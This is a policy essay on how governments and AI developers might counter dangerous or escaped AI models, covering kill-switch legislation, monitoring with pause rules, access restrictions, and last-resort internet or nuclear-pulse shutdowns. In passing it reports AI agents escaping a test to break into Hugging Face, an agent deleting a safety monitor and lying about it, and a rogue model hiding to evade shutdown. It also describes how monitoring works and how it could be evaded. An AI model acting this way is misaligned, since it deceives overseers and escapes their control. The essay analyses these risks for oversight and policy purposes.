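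Much of Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about economics. The signatories want cheaper AI, more competition and customers who don't depend on one supplier. They also argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparable models, and that a world relying on a few closed models has a few single points of failure. What happened in June supports the second argument. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any of them who used those models for defence lost access through no fault of their own, whereas nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in this way.

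Dario Amodei objects to open weights for the same reason: a developer cannot revoke or update them after release. The signatories concede that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing power and shared testing tools.

The signatories also compare open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers can usually correct a mistake in ordinary software, and the correction protects users who install it. But if researchers find that an open model will help with an attack and publish a safer version, attackers will keep the old one.

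Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it can supply.

### Defensive technology and AI "police"

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more selective argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, an approach he calls "d/acc". He thinks people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines to guard against pandemics, and mathematically verified software to guard against hackers.

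This supports wide access to defensive tools, but not necessarily to every capable model. Wide access to a model that is equally good at attack and defence doesn't by itself shift the balance between them. In January 2025 Buterin also wrote that, if legal liability proved too weak, he would favour having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Schneier agrees with him about strengthening defence but considers pauses futile.

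Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, opposes restrictions on access and has long supported the open release of models, but he accepts using AI to stop a dangerous AI. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he suggested that if a malicious person built an evil general AI, large and well-funded groups could build specialised AIs to take it down, as a kind of police.

The researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes a version of the argument that LeCun marked as not really serious. A malevolent general AI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world, while a specialised AI could devote everything to destroying it, and so would win if both had the same computing power. The argument identifies an advantage of specialisation, but it assumes that the specialist can find its target and that the two sides have equal resources. The specialist would also lose its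 advantage if a rogue model put off its larger plans and concentrated on hiding, as it might.

LeCun's police AIs would need to be better than the rogue model only at stopping it, so they might not need the general superiority that escalation requires. Wide access would let more groups build police AIs, but it would also let more people build the rogue systems that the police AIs would have to stop.

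### Verified access for defenders

A company can give defenders stronger tools without giving them to everyone. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, and in April it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members get fewer refusals once they prove who they are. Those in the highest tiers can apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training a version of a public model to refuse less security work. It can, for example, check a compiled program for malicious code without the source code.

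OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers identity checks and objective criteria. Anthropic was much more restrictive at the time. It gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

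By October Anthropic had opened its own scheme to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks |
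| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The first tier covers the kind of work that Hugging Face needed to do in July. Applicants must verify their identity, and organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. These precautions matter because anyone who stole a verified account would gain the defender's privileges, and the July agents exploited exposed credentials.

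Verified access addresses much of Delangue's complaint, but only for people who enrol before an attack. A company that applied during an attack as fast as July's could still be waiting for approval when the attack ended, even if Anthropic met its two-day target. OpenAI's programme already existed in July, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. For this reason, an editorial in Mint proposes clearing security responders in advance.

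Some drawbacks remain even for members. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work. It generally requires members to let it retain their data, whereas Hugging Face could keep everything on its own servers. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees policy violations. A defender would therefore be wise to keep a local model as a backup, but under approved-only access could do so only if the government had cleared one.

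A government could approve some models for the public and others only for verified defenders. That would keep much of the benefit of wide access while helping attackers less, though how much less depends on whether they can get an equally good model elsewhere.

### When wide access would reduce the danger

General release also helps attackers. In July the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, in which an AI agent carried out the extortion without human direction. A later version targeted companies' trained AI models, which are expensive to replace. Wide access makes people safer only if it helps defenders more than it helps attackers.

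If attackers make A serious attempts a year, a fraction s of them succeed, and each success does damage D on average, the expected annual damage is A × s × D. Wider access probably increases A, because more people can attack competently, and it should reduce s, because more defenders can find flaws and notice intruders. If D stays the same and attempts triple, defenders must cut the success rate to less than a third of its old level for expected damage to fall. Neither Schneier nor the signatories of the open letter estimate these quantities.

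If Schneier is right that attackers already have equivalent models, wide access will hardly help them, and even a small improvement in defence would justify it. If he is wrong, defence would have to improve much more to offset what attackers gain.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 20 serious flaws and a 95% chance of repairing each one before an attacker finds it. If these chances are independent, the probability that an attacker finds at least one flaw before it is repaired is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Raising the chance of repair to 99.9% lowers this to about 2%. A model may therefore give defenders little protection until it helps them find nearly all of their flaws.

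But getting in is usually only the first step. If an intruder needs eight further steps and defenders have a 30% chance of noticing each one, the intruder completes all eight unnoticed only about 6% of the time. Defenders also have to act on what they notice. Hugging Face's systems detected the July intrusion, but the agents had spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

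Not every organisation can use AI to find and repair its own weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists utilities, hospitals, financial firms and communications systems among those at greater risk as capable AI spreads. A small hospital may have nobody to run a model or install the repairs it suggests, and attackers can choose the weakest target. A few well-equipped teams could solve part of the problem by using restricted models to repair software that many organisations share. But those teams cannot find every password a hospital has left exposed, so local defenders still need their own tools.

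If defenders get a model first, they can fix software flaws before attackers have the same help. The head start is useful only if it lasts long enough for defenders to find the flaws, write fixes and get people to install them. A government could accept this argument and still favour wide access after a delay.

The case for wide access is much weaker when a model could help someone make biological weapons. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop, manufacture and give to people. Giving more people a model with expert knowledge of viruses would help attackers long before it produced a comparable defence. So someone could want hacking tools to be widely available and still agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that developers should not release the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skill.

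## The case for shutting systems down instead

Wide access and escalation both use more AI to counter a dangerous model. Some people would instead shut the model down, or slow the development of new ones, before deploying anything stronger. They argue that if a developer loses control of a model, the developer's control methods have failed, and a stronger model made with the same methods could fail in the same way and do more harm. Shutting a model down does not require trusting another one, and it gives people time to find out what went wrong.

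The events of 2026 mostly favour shutting systems down, since the developers could have ended the year's known breaches by stopping their own computers. The damage at Hugging Face is also a reason against using one model to pursue another, because the pursuing model would need the same persistence and skill at working with other agents as the internal model that did most of that damage.

### Krueger's objection

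The AI researcher David Krueger asks whether defeating a rogue superintelligence would mean racing to hand power to other AI systems. People could insist on using only AIs that predictably follow simple instructions, such as an order to shoot a particular robot. But those AIs might lose to an opponent that plans and acts at superhuman speed. To win, people might have to delegate the whole war effort to equally fast AIs, and so lose the control they were fighting to keep.

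He also asks whether the race would ever end. Someone could keep a copy of a model on a disconnected disk, so nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. If a rogue model that may be hiding somewhere is a reason to build a stronger defender this year, it is an equally good reason next year, and the response to one emergency would become a permanent argument against slowing down.

Krueger had taken part in an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of very rapid AI progress. The AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players shut AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. But they took a few months to do this properly, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre everyone else and that they had therefore lost.

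The exercise is awkward for both sides. Shutdown failed because it came too late, but Krueger adds that the players had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. (An exercise like this reveals what well-informed people find plausible, which is much weaker evidence than a real event.)

One possible way out is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano set out in 2019. It holds that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with aligned AIs and similar resources could do equally well. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could copy it. If the assumption is true, influence is roughly proportional to resources. Aligned AIs that started with 99% of the world's computers, money and factories would end up with about 99% of the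 influence, and one escaped model with few resources would pose little threat.

Krueger doubts that this helps. The assumption applies only once somebody has solved alignment, and a rogue model shows that the problem is unsolved. Even then, copying a ruthless opponent could be terrible for people, who, unlike AIs, need air, food and a habitable planet. Krueger also thinks Christiano's worst case sounds dodgy. As Krueger describes it, the conflict might tear the earth apart while the aligned AI keeps humans "on ice", as minds stored on a computer, until it is over.

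Krueger's deeper complaint is that a careful developer would want to stop at each step until it understood its latest system, but a side that has to match its opponent's pace cannot. To him, Christiano's argument seems to assume that nobody needs to stop, because the aligned AI is perfectly aligned and can build other AIs without any risk that they will go rogue.

These are strong reasons to doubt that an open-ended contest would end well. They are weaker reasons to oppose a limited operation, such as using an existing model to find copies of a less capable one on a few hundred servers. Stopping AI development after an escape also carries a risk, because a hidden model that can obtain more computing power could keep improving during the pause. A long pause would therefore be safe only if the authorities could prevent the model from obtaining large numbers of chips.

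### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to stop their models running, cut off users and shut systems down. It would also let the government order them to take these steps.

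The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to any company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, considering factors such as how developers make their models' weights available.

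Any of four events counts as a "covered incident", provided that it happens outside red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
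- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might suspend some accounts and leave the rest of a service running. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Defying an order could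 cost a company up to $20 million a day.

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, compares this power to recalling contaminated food or defective cars. He says that when the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models in June, the government had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His criticism is fair, and the graduated steps in the bill are an improvement.

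Lieu also says that the bill would let the government act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The text is narrower, because the Secretary may give an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred. A credible risk of an incident is enough only for the measures that a company might have to keep ready, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its abilities. The list of incidents includes concealment and unintended goals, so the Secretary could sometimes act before any serious damage. But the Secretary could not give an emergency order against a model that looked dangerous and had not yet misbehaved.

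Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would apply to the incident that prompted it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, and one of the models was not on sale. A government lawyer could argue that agents breaking into another company's servers are no longer part of the test, but the bill's exemption for tests would give OpenAI's lawyers a good answer. Congress could fix this by exempting only tests that stay inside a controlled environment.

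Even with that change, the government could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI did not know about it at the time and the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Verification would have been more useful. OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down the responsible models, and an outside inspection might have found that version sooner.

As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when he becomes chair of the House Democrats' caucus. If it fails, he will be better placed to try again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers and that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

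Lieu and the Republican representative Brett Guthrie both endorsed a kill switch in October but rejected slowing AI development, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Guthrie's reason was that China would not stop. The bill would let a government stop one dangerous system but leave every company free to build the next one, so it would not satisfy someone who shares Krueger's concerns.

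### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A kill switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged companies to focus on continuous automated monitoring. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in August, with a rule assigning the burden of proof after an alarm.

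OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

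Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas OpenAI let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. This default makes sense because a pause usually costs far less than an attack. If a pause costs c and an attack that nobody stops costs D, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds c/D. If a pause costs $100,000 and an attack costs $100 million, any chance above one in a thousand justifies pausing.

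A pause also looks fast enough for an attack like July's. If OpenAI meets both 30-minute targets, it would pause the agents within about an hour of the first detection. The July agents took far longer than that to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. The margin would be smaller for an attack as fast as the ARTEX intrusions.

OpenAI applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it extended the monitoring to every use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is a large recurring expense that a competitor could avoid by not monitoring its models.

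OpenAI also built a faster form of shutdown into its products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that monitors for Astra automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action, while a task running through the API ends. OpenAI admits that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

This approach depends on monitors, and a capable model may interfere with them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions the concern that models could one day bypass a kill switch. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a small, similar case in October, in which an Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. So even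 a policy of stopping first would probably rely on AI to watch AI, though the monitoring model would have permission to be on the systems it watches and would not need to pursue another model.

### Calls to slow development

A pause after an alarm lasts hours or days, but some people in the industry want to slow the whole field so that companies do not build models they cannot monitor. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an op-ed republished by Ted Lieu's office, reports that in early August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the federal government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which does not exist yet, rather than an immediate halt.

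Amodei followed in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier". Besides the evaluators he wants to station inside companies, he called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. The request was notable because the business of the company he heads depends on having one of the best models.

By then OpenAI had shown that a company can pause on its own, at least briefly. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. In September it paused again, halting training and testing of its most capable models. The company later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind competitors that continue.

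On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a standard under which developers would agree on a limit to how capable their models may become. They would not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. He said the matter was urgent because AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace improvements in monitoring.

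Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower numbers mean better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data. A later model began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Between those two scores, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be roughly 50%.

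The measure is attractive because it does not require anyone to guess which dangerous skill will appear next. But companies would have trouble comparing their scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first has a loss per token of 1.0, while the second has about 0.77 and looks far more advanced.

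Developers could fix this by measuring the loss per character. A harder problem, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could stay within the limit and still produce a more dangerous system. The limit also would not restrict how many copies of a model may work together, which mattered a great deal in July.

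On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made the proposal company policy. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can still monitor their models. The limits could loosen as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

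Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their post's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, escalating to a well-intentioned model would not be enough. People would also have to understand what that model was doing, which would be harder the more capable it was.

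No other developer had publicly agreed to Pachocki's limits when he announced them, and voluntary limits would do little to constrain a developer that refused to join. The calls for restraint are good evidence that people who build these models fear losing control of them, but so far they have led only to short pauses at individual companies.

### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone if restraint failed and a model spread to computers around the world. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, assumes that the model is an imminent threat to the government or to humanity, since nothing less would justify the damage these options would cause. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his analysis covers only cases where an ordinary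 kill switch no longer works.

Shutting down the internet would be a way to stop a rogue model copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three methods.

The first method would attack routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. A small group of very large networks, called Tier 1 providers, carries traffic between the rest. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. For this to work, the US government would have to gain control of nearly all these providers at the same moment, although most are probably based abroad. The providers would have to be able to stop routing quickly, and the model would have to be unable to build fast new routes through smaller or private networks. Vermeer thinks a highly capable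 model might well be able to build such routes.

A government could instead attack the domain name system, which turns readable names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is probably the more practical option. But many other servers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. A model that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the names, so the method would disable the internet more reliably for people than for the rogue model.

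The most thorough method is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 internet exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another, are active worldwide. Submarine cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Closing all the exchange points would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. But traffic is concentrated, so disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Satellites, connections within countries and large companies' private links would still work.

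Vermeer concludes that this would slow the internet but not stop it. Slowing it could still help, because models are large files. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A government that could not halt the spread might therefore gain days to find the infected machines. This benefit would be smaller if the model had already copied itself widely, or if a much smaller version were dangerous enough.

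Shutting down the internet would cause enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants all depend on it. Existing copies of the dangerous model would also keep running, and the people removing them would have to organise a worldwide search without the internet.

### Nuclear pulses

The other last resort is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, and the pulses would induce high voltages in wires and circuits below. Such a pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could permanently damage small components.

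A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse is much weaker over most of that area. Vermeer estimates that it exceeds 75% of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. In his notional case, a government would need roughly 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100. The government would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

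The plan would work only if four things were true:

1. The pulses would do enough damage to the computers that matter. Nobody can know this without trying it, and buildings give considerable protection. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better protected buildings.
2. The government would have enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
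3. The attack would hurt the rogue model more than it hurt people's ability to fight it. The pulses could wreck power grids, while a model with protected machines or stored copies might recover.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without prior communication, the launches would look exactly like a nuclear first strike.

Vermeer thinks all four may be extremely unlikely to hold. If the authorities knew which data centres the model was using, they could cut the power there with far less harm. A nuclear pulse would be tempting only if they did not know where the model was, but then they would have to cover the largest area and would be least sure of success.

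### The reply from advocates of escalation

An advocate of escalation can reply that this leaves no good option once a model has spread. Shutting down the internet hurts everyone without removing the model, and nuclear pulses could start the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. A pursuing model could at least target the infected machines and leave hospitals and power stations running. On this view, a government that refuses to prepare one relies on every developer in every country to stop every dangerous model in time.

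The reply is right that neither OpenAI's pause rule nor an order under the Kill Switch Act could stop a copy running on someone else's hardware. But the failure of the other options does not show that pursuit would succeed, and Vermeer considers AI tools for the purpose speculative and risky too. He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent this one from happening. That favours shutting a system down early, while a developer still controls the machines.

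A government that wanted both options would also have to decide which to use first. A pursuing model needs working networks to reach the machines it is supposed to clean, so cutting the internet to contain a rogue model would also obstruct the pursuer. But leaving the internet on would give the rogue model more time to spread.

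## Whether access limits reach the dangerous models

Shutting down a dangerous model and using a stronger one to contain it both happen after something has gone wrong. Supporters of approved-only access hope to act earlier, by keeping a dangerous model out of public use until a government has examined it. That helps only if the public would otherwise be using the dangerous models. In 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the newest American models, and its experience gives some idea of which dangers such limits can address.

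### The American restrictions of June 2026

The government started with voluntary arrangements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department testing centre evaluate their models before release, though officials were not blocking any, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). President Trump planned to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May. He held off over worries about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and signed a similar order on 2 June.

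The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. Under the order's wording, this period comes before a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", so the public could wait considerably longer than the month that news reports often describe. The order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

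Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Both products used the same underlying model, but Fable was public and had more safeguards, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, the company switched both off for everyone on 12 June. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

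Lutnick gave no reason in the letter beyond citing laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

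Alex Stamos, who had organised the security leaders' letter against the restrictions, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the restrictions had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that were absent from other public models, including Chinese ones.

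His challenge is persuasive about the jailbreak that Amazon found, since Lutnick's letter contained nothing to rebut it. But Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a much broader jailbreak, and a government could reasonably worry about that regardless of what Amazon's example showed. The government would then have had the same reason to restrict every comparable model, including those already on the market, but it did not.

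On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed offline, although it had more safeguards. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, because Mythos had a short list of known users and Fable was open to anyone.

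On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. The company said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, though combining it with other tools could bring unforeseen risks. OpenAI called the limit temporary and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman had told employees much the same in a memo, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI was willing to work on what it called a repeatable process for future releases, so its complaint was mainly about officials choosing customers case by case, and less about testing.

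Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. It also promised to give the authorities future models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score the severity of jailbreaks. OpenAI released Sol more widely in July.

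Before the July attack, agents inside OpenAI had found a way to the internet by 26 May, before Trump signed his order. An alert followed on 27 June, the day after Sol's restricted launch, but OpenAI's staff decided it did not require stopping the test. While the government was deciding which 20 customers could safely use Sol, OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards alongside another model that had no customers.

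### The White House's continuing role

On 17 July CNBC reported that the arrangement would last. According to The Next Web's account of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, two people familiar with the matter said Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners who get their strongest hacking models. Approval would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. A fuller version of the denial, in the Greek outlet reporter.gr, adds that companies still decide when and how widely to release a model.

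Both accounts may be roughly right. The June order already provided for developers and officials to select trusted partners together, and a company could formally refuse. But according to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A directive then forced it to do so. Other companies therefore have an obvious reason to think they may be forced to comply if they refuse a request.

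The administration finished its framework in August, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The best public account of its contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on people briefed at White House meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release.

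Outsiders found the system hard to follow. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview given to larger companies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes confusion about the trusted partner programme.

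According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a group of American organisations, but the institute did test OpenAI's Astra before release. If one government's approval process delays another's testing, some flaws may remain for longer than they would without the approval system.

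The administration is also addressing what happens inside the companies. Six of them signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, and officials met them on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to announce how they would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't depend on whether a model is for sale, so they could cover the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face if the companies keep them.

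### China's registration system

China has the closest existing system to approved-only access. Under Article 17 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any general chatbot fits that description. In practice, companies wait to launch until the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has reviewed their documents and test results and the filing has gone through. The regulator has cleared hundreds of services, so large-scale approval is at least administratively possible.

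A technical standard from February 2024 requires a company to test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making a model useless.

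The Chinese test questions cover 31 risks, mostly involving political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and other people's rights. A model could answer all of them acceptably and still be able to break out of a sandbox. China's experience therefore supports the claim that a state can run an approval system, but it is poor evidence that approval prevents loss of control.

Article 2 of the measures also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore run the equivalent of OpenAI's internal model without approval under these rules. Because the measures govern services, they have not stopped Z.ai and Moonshot AI from publishing model weights for anyone to download. Article 20 lets the regulator arrange technical measures against foreign services that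 break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Under European law, a developer can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, and the European Commission can intervene afterwards. The AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

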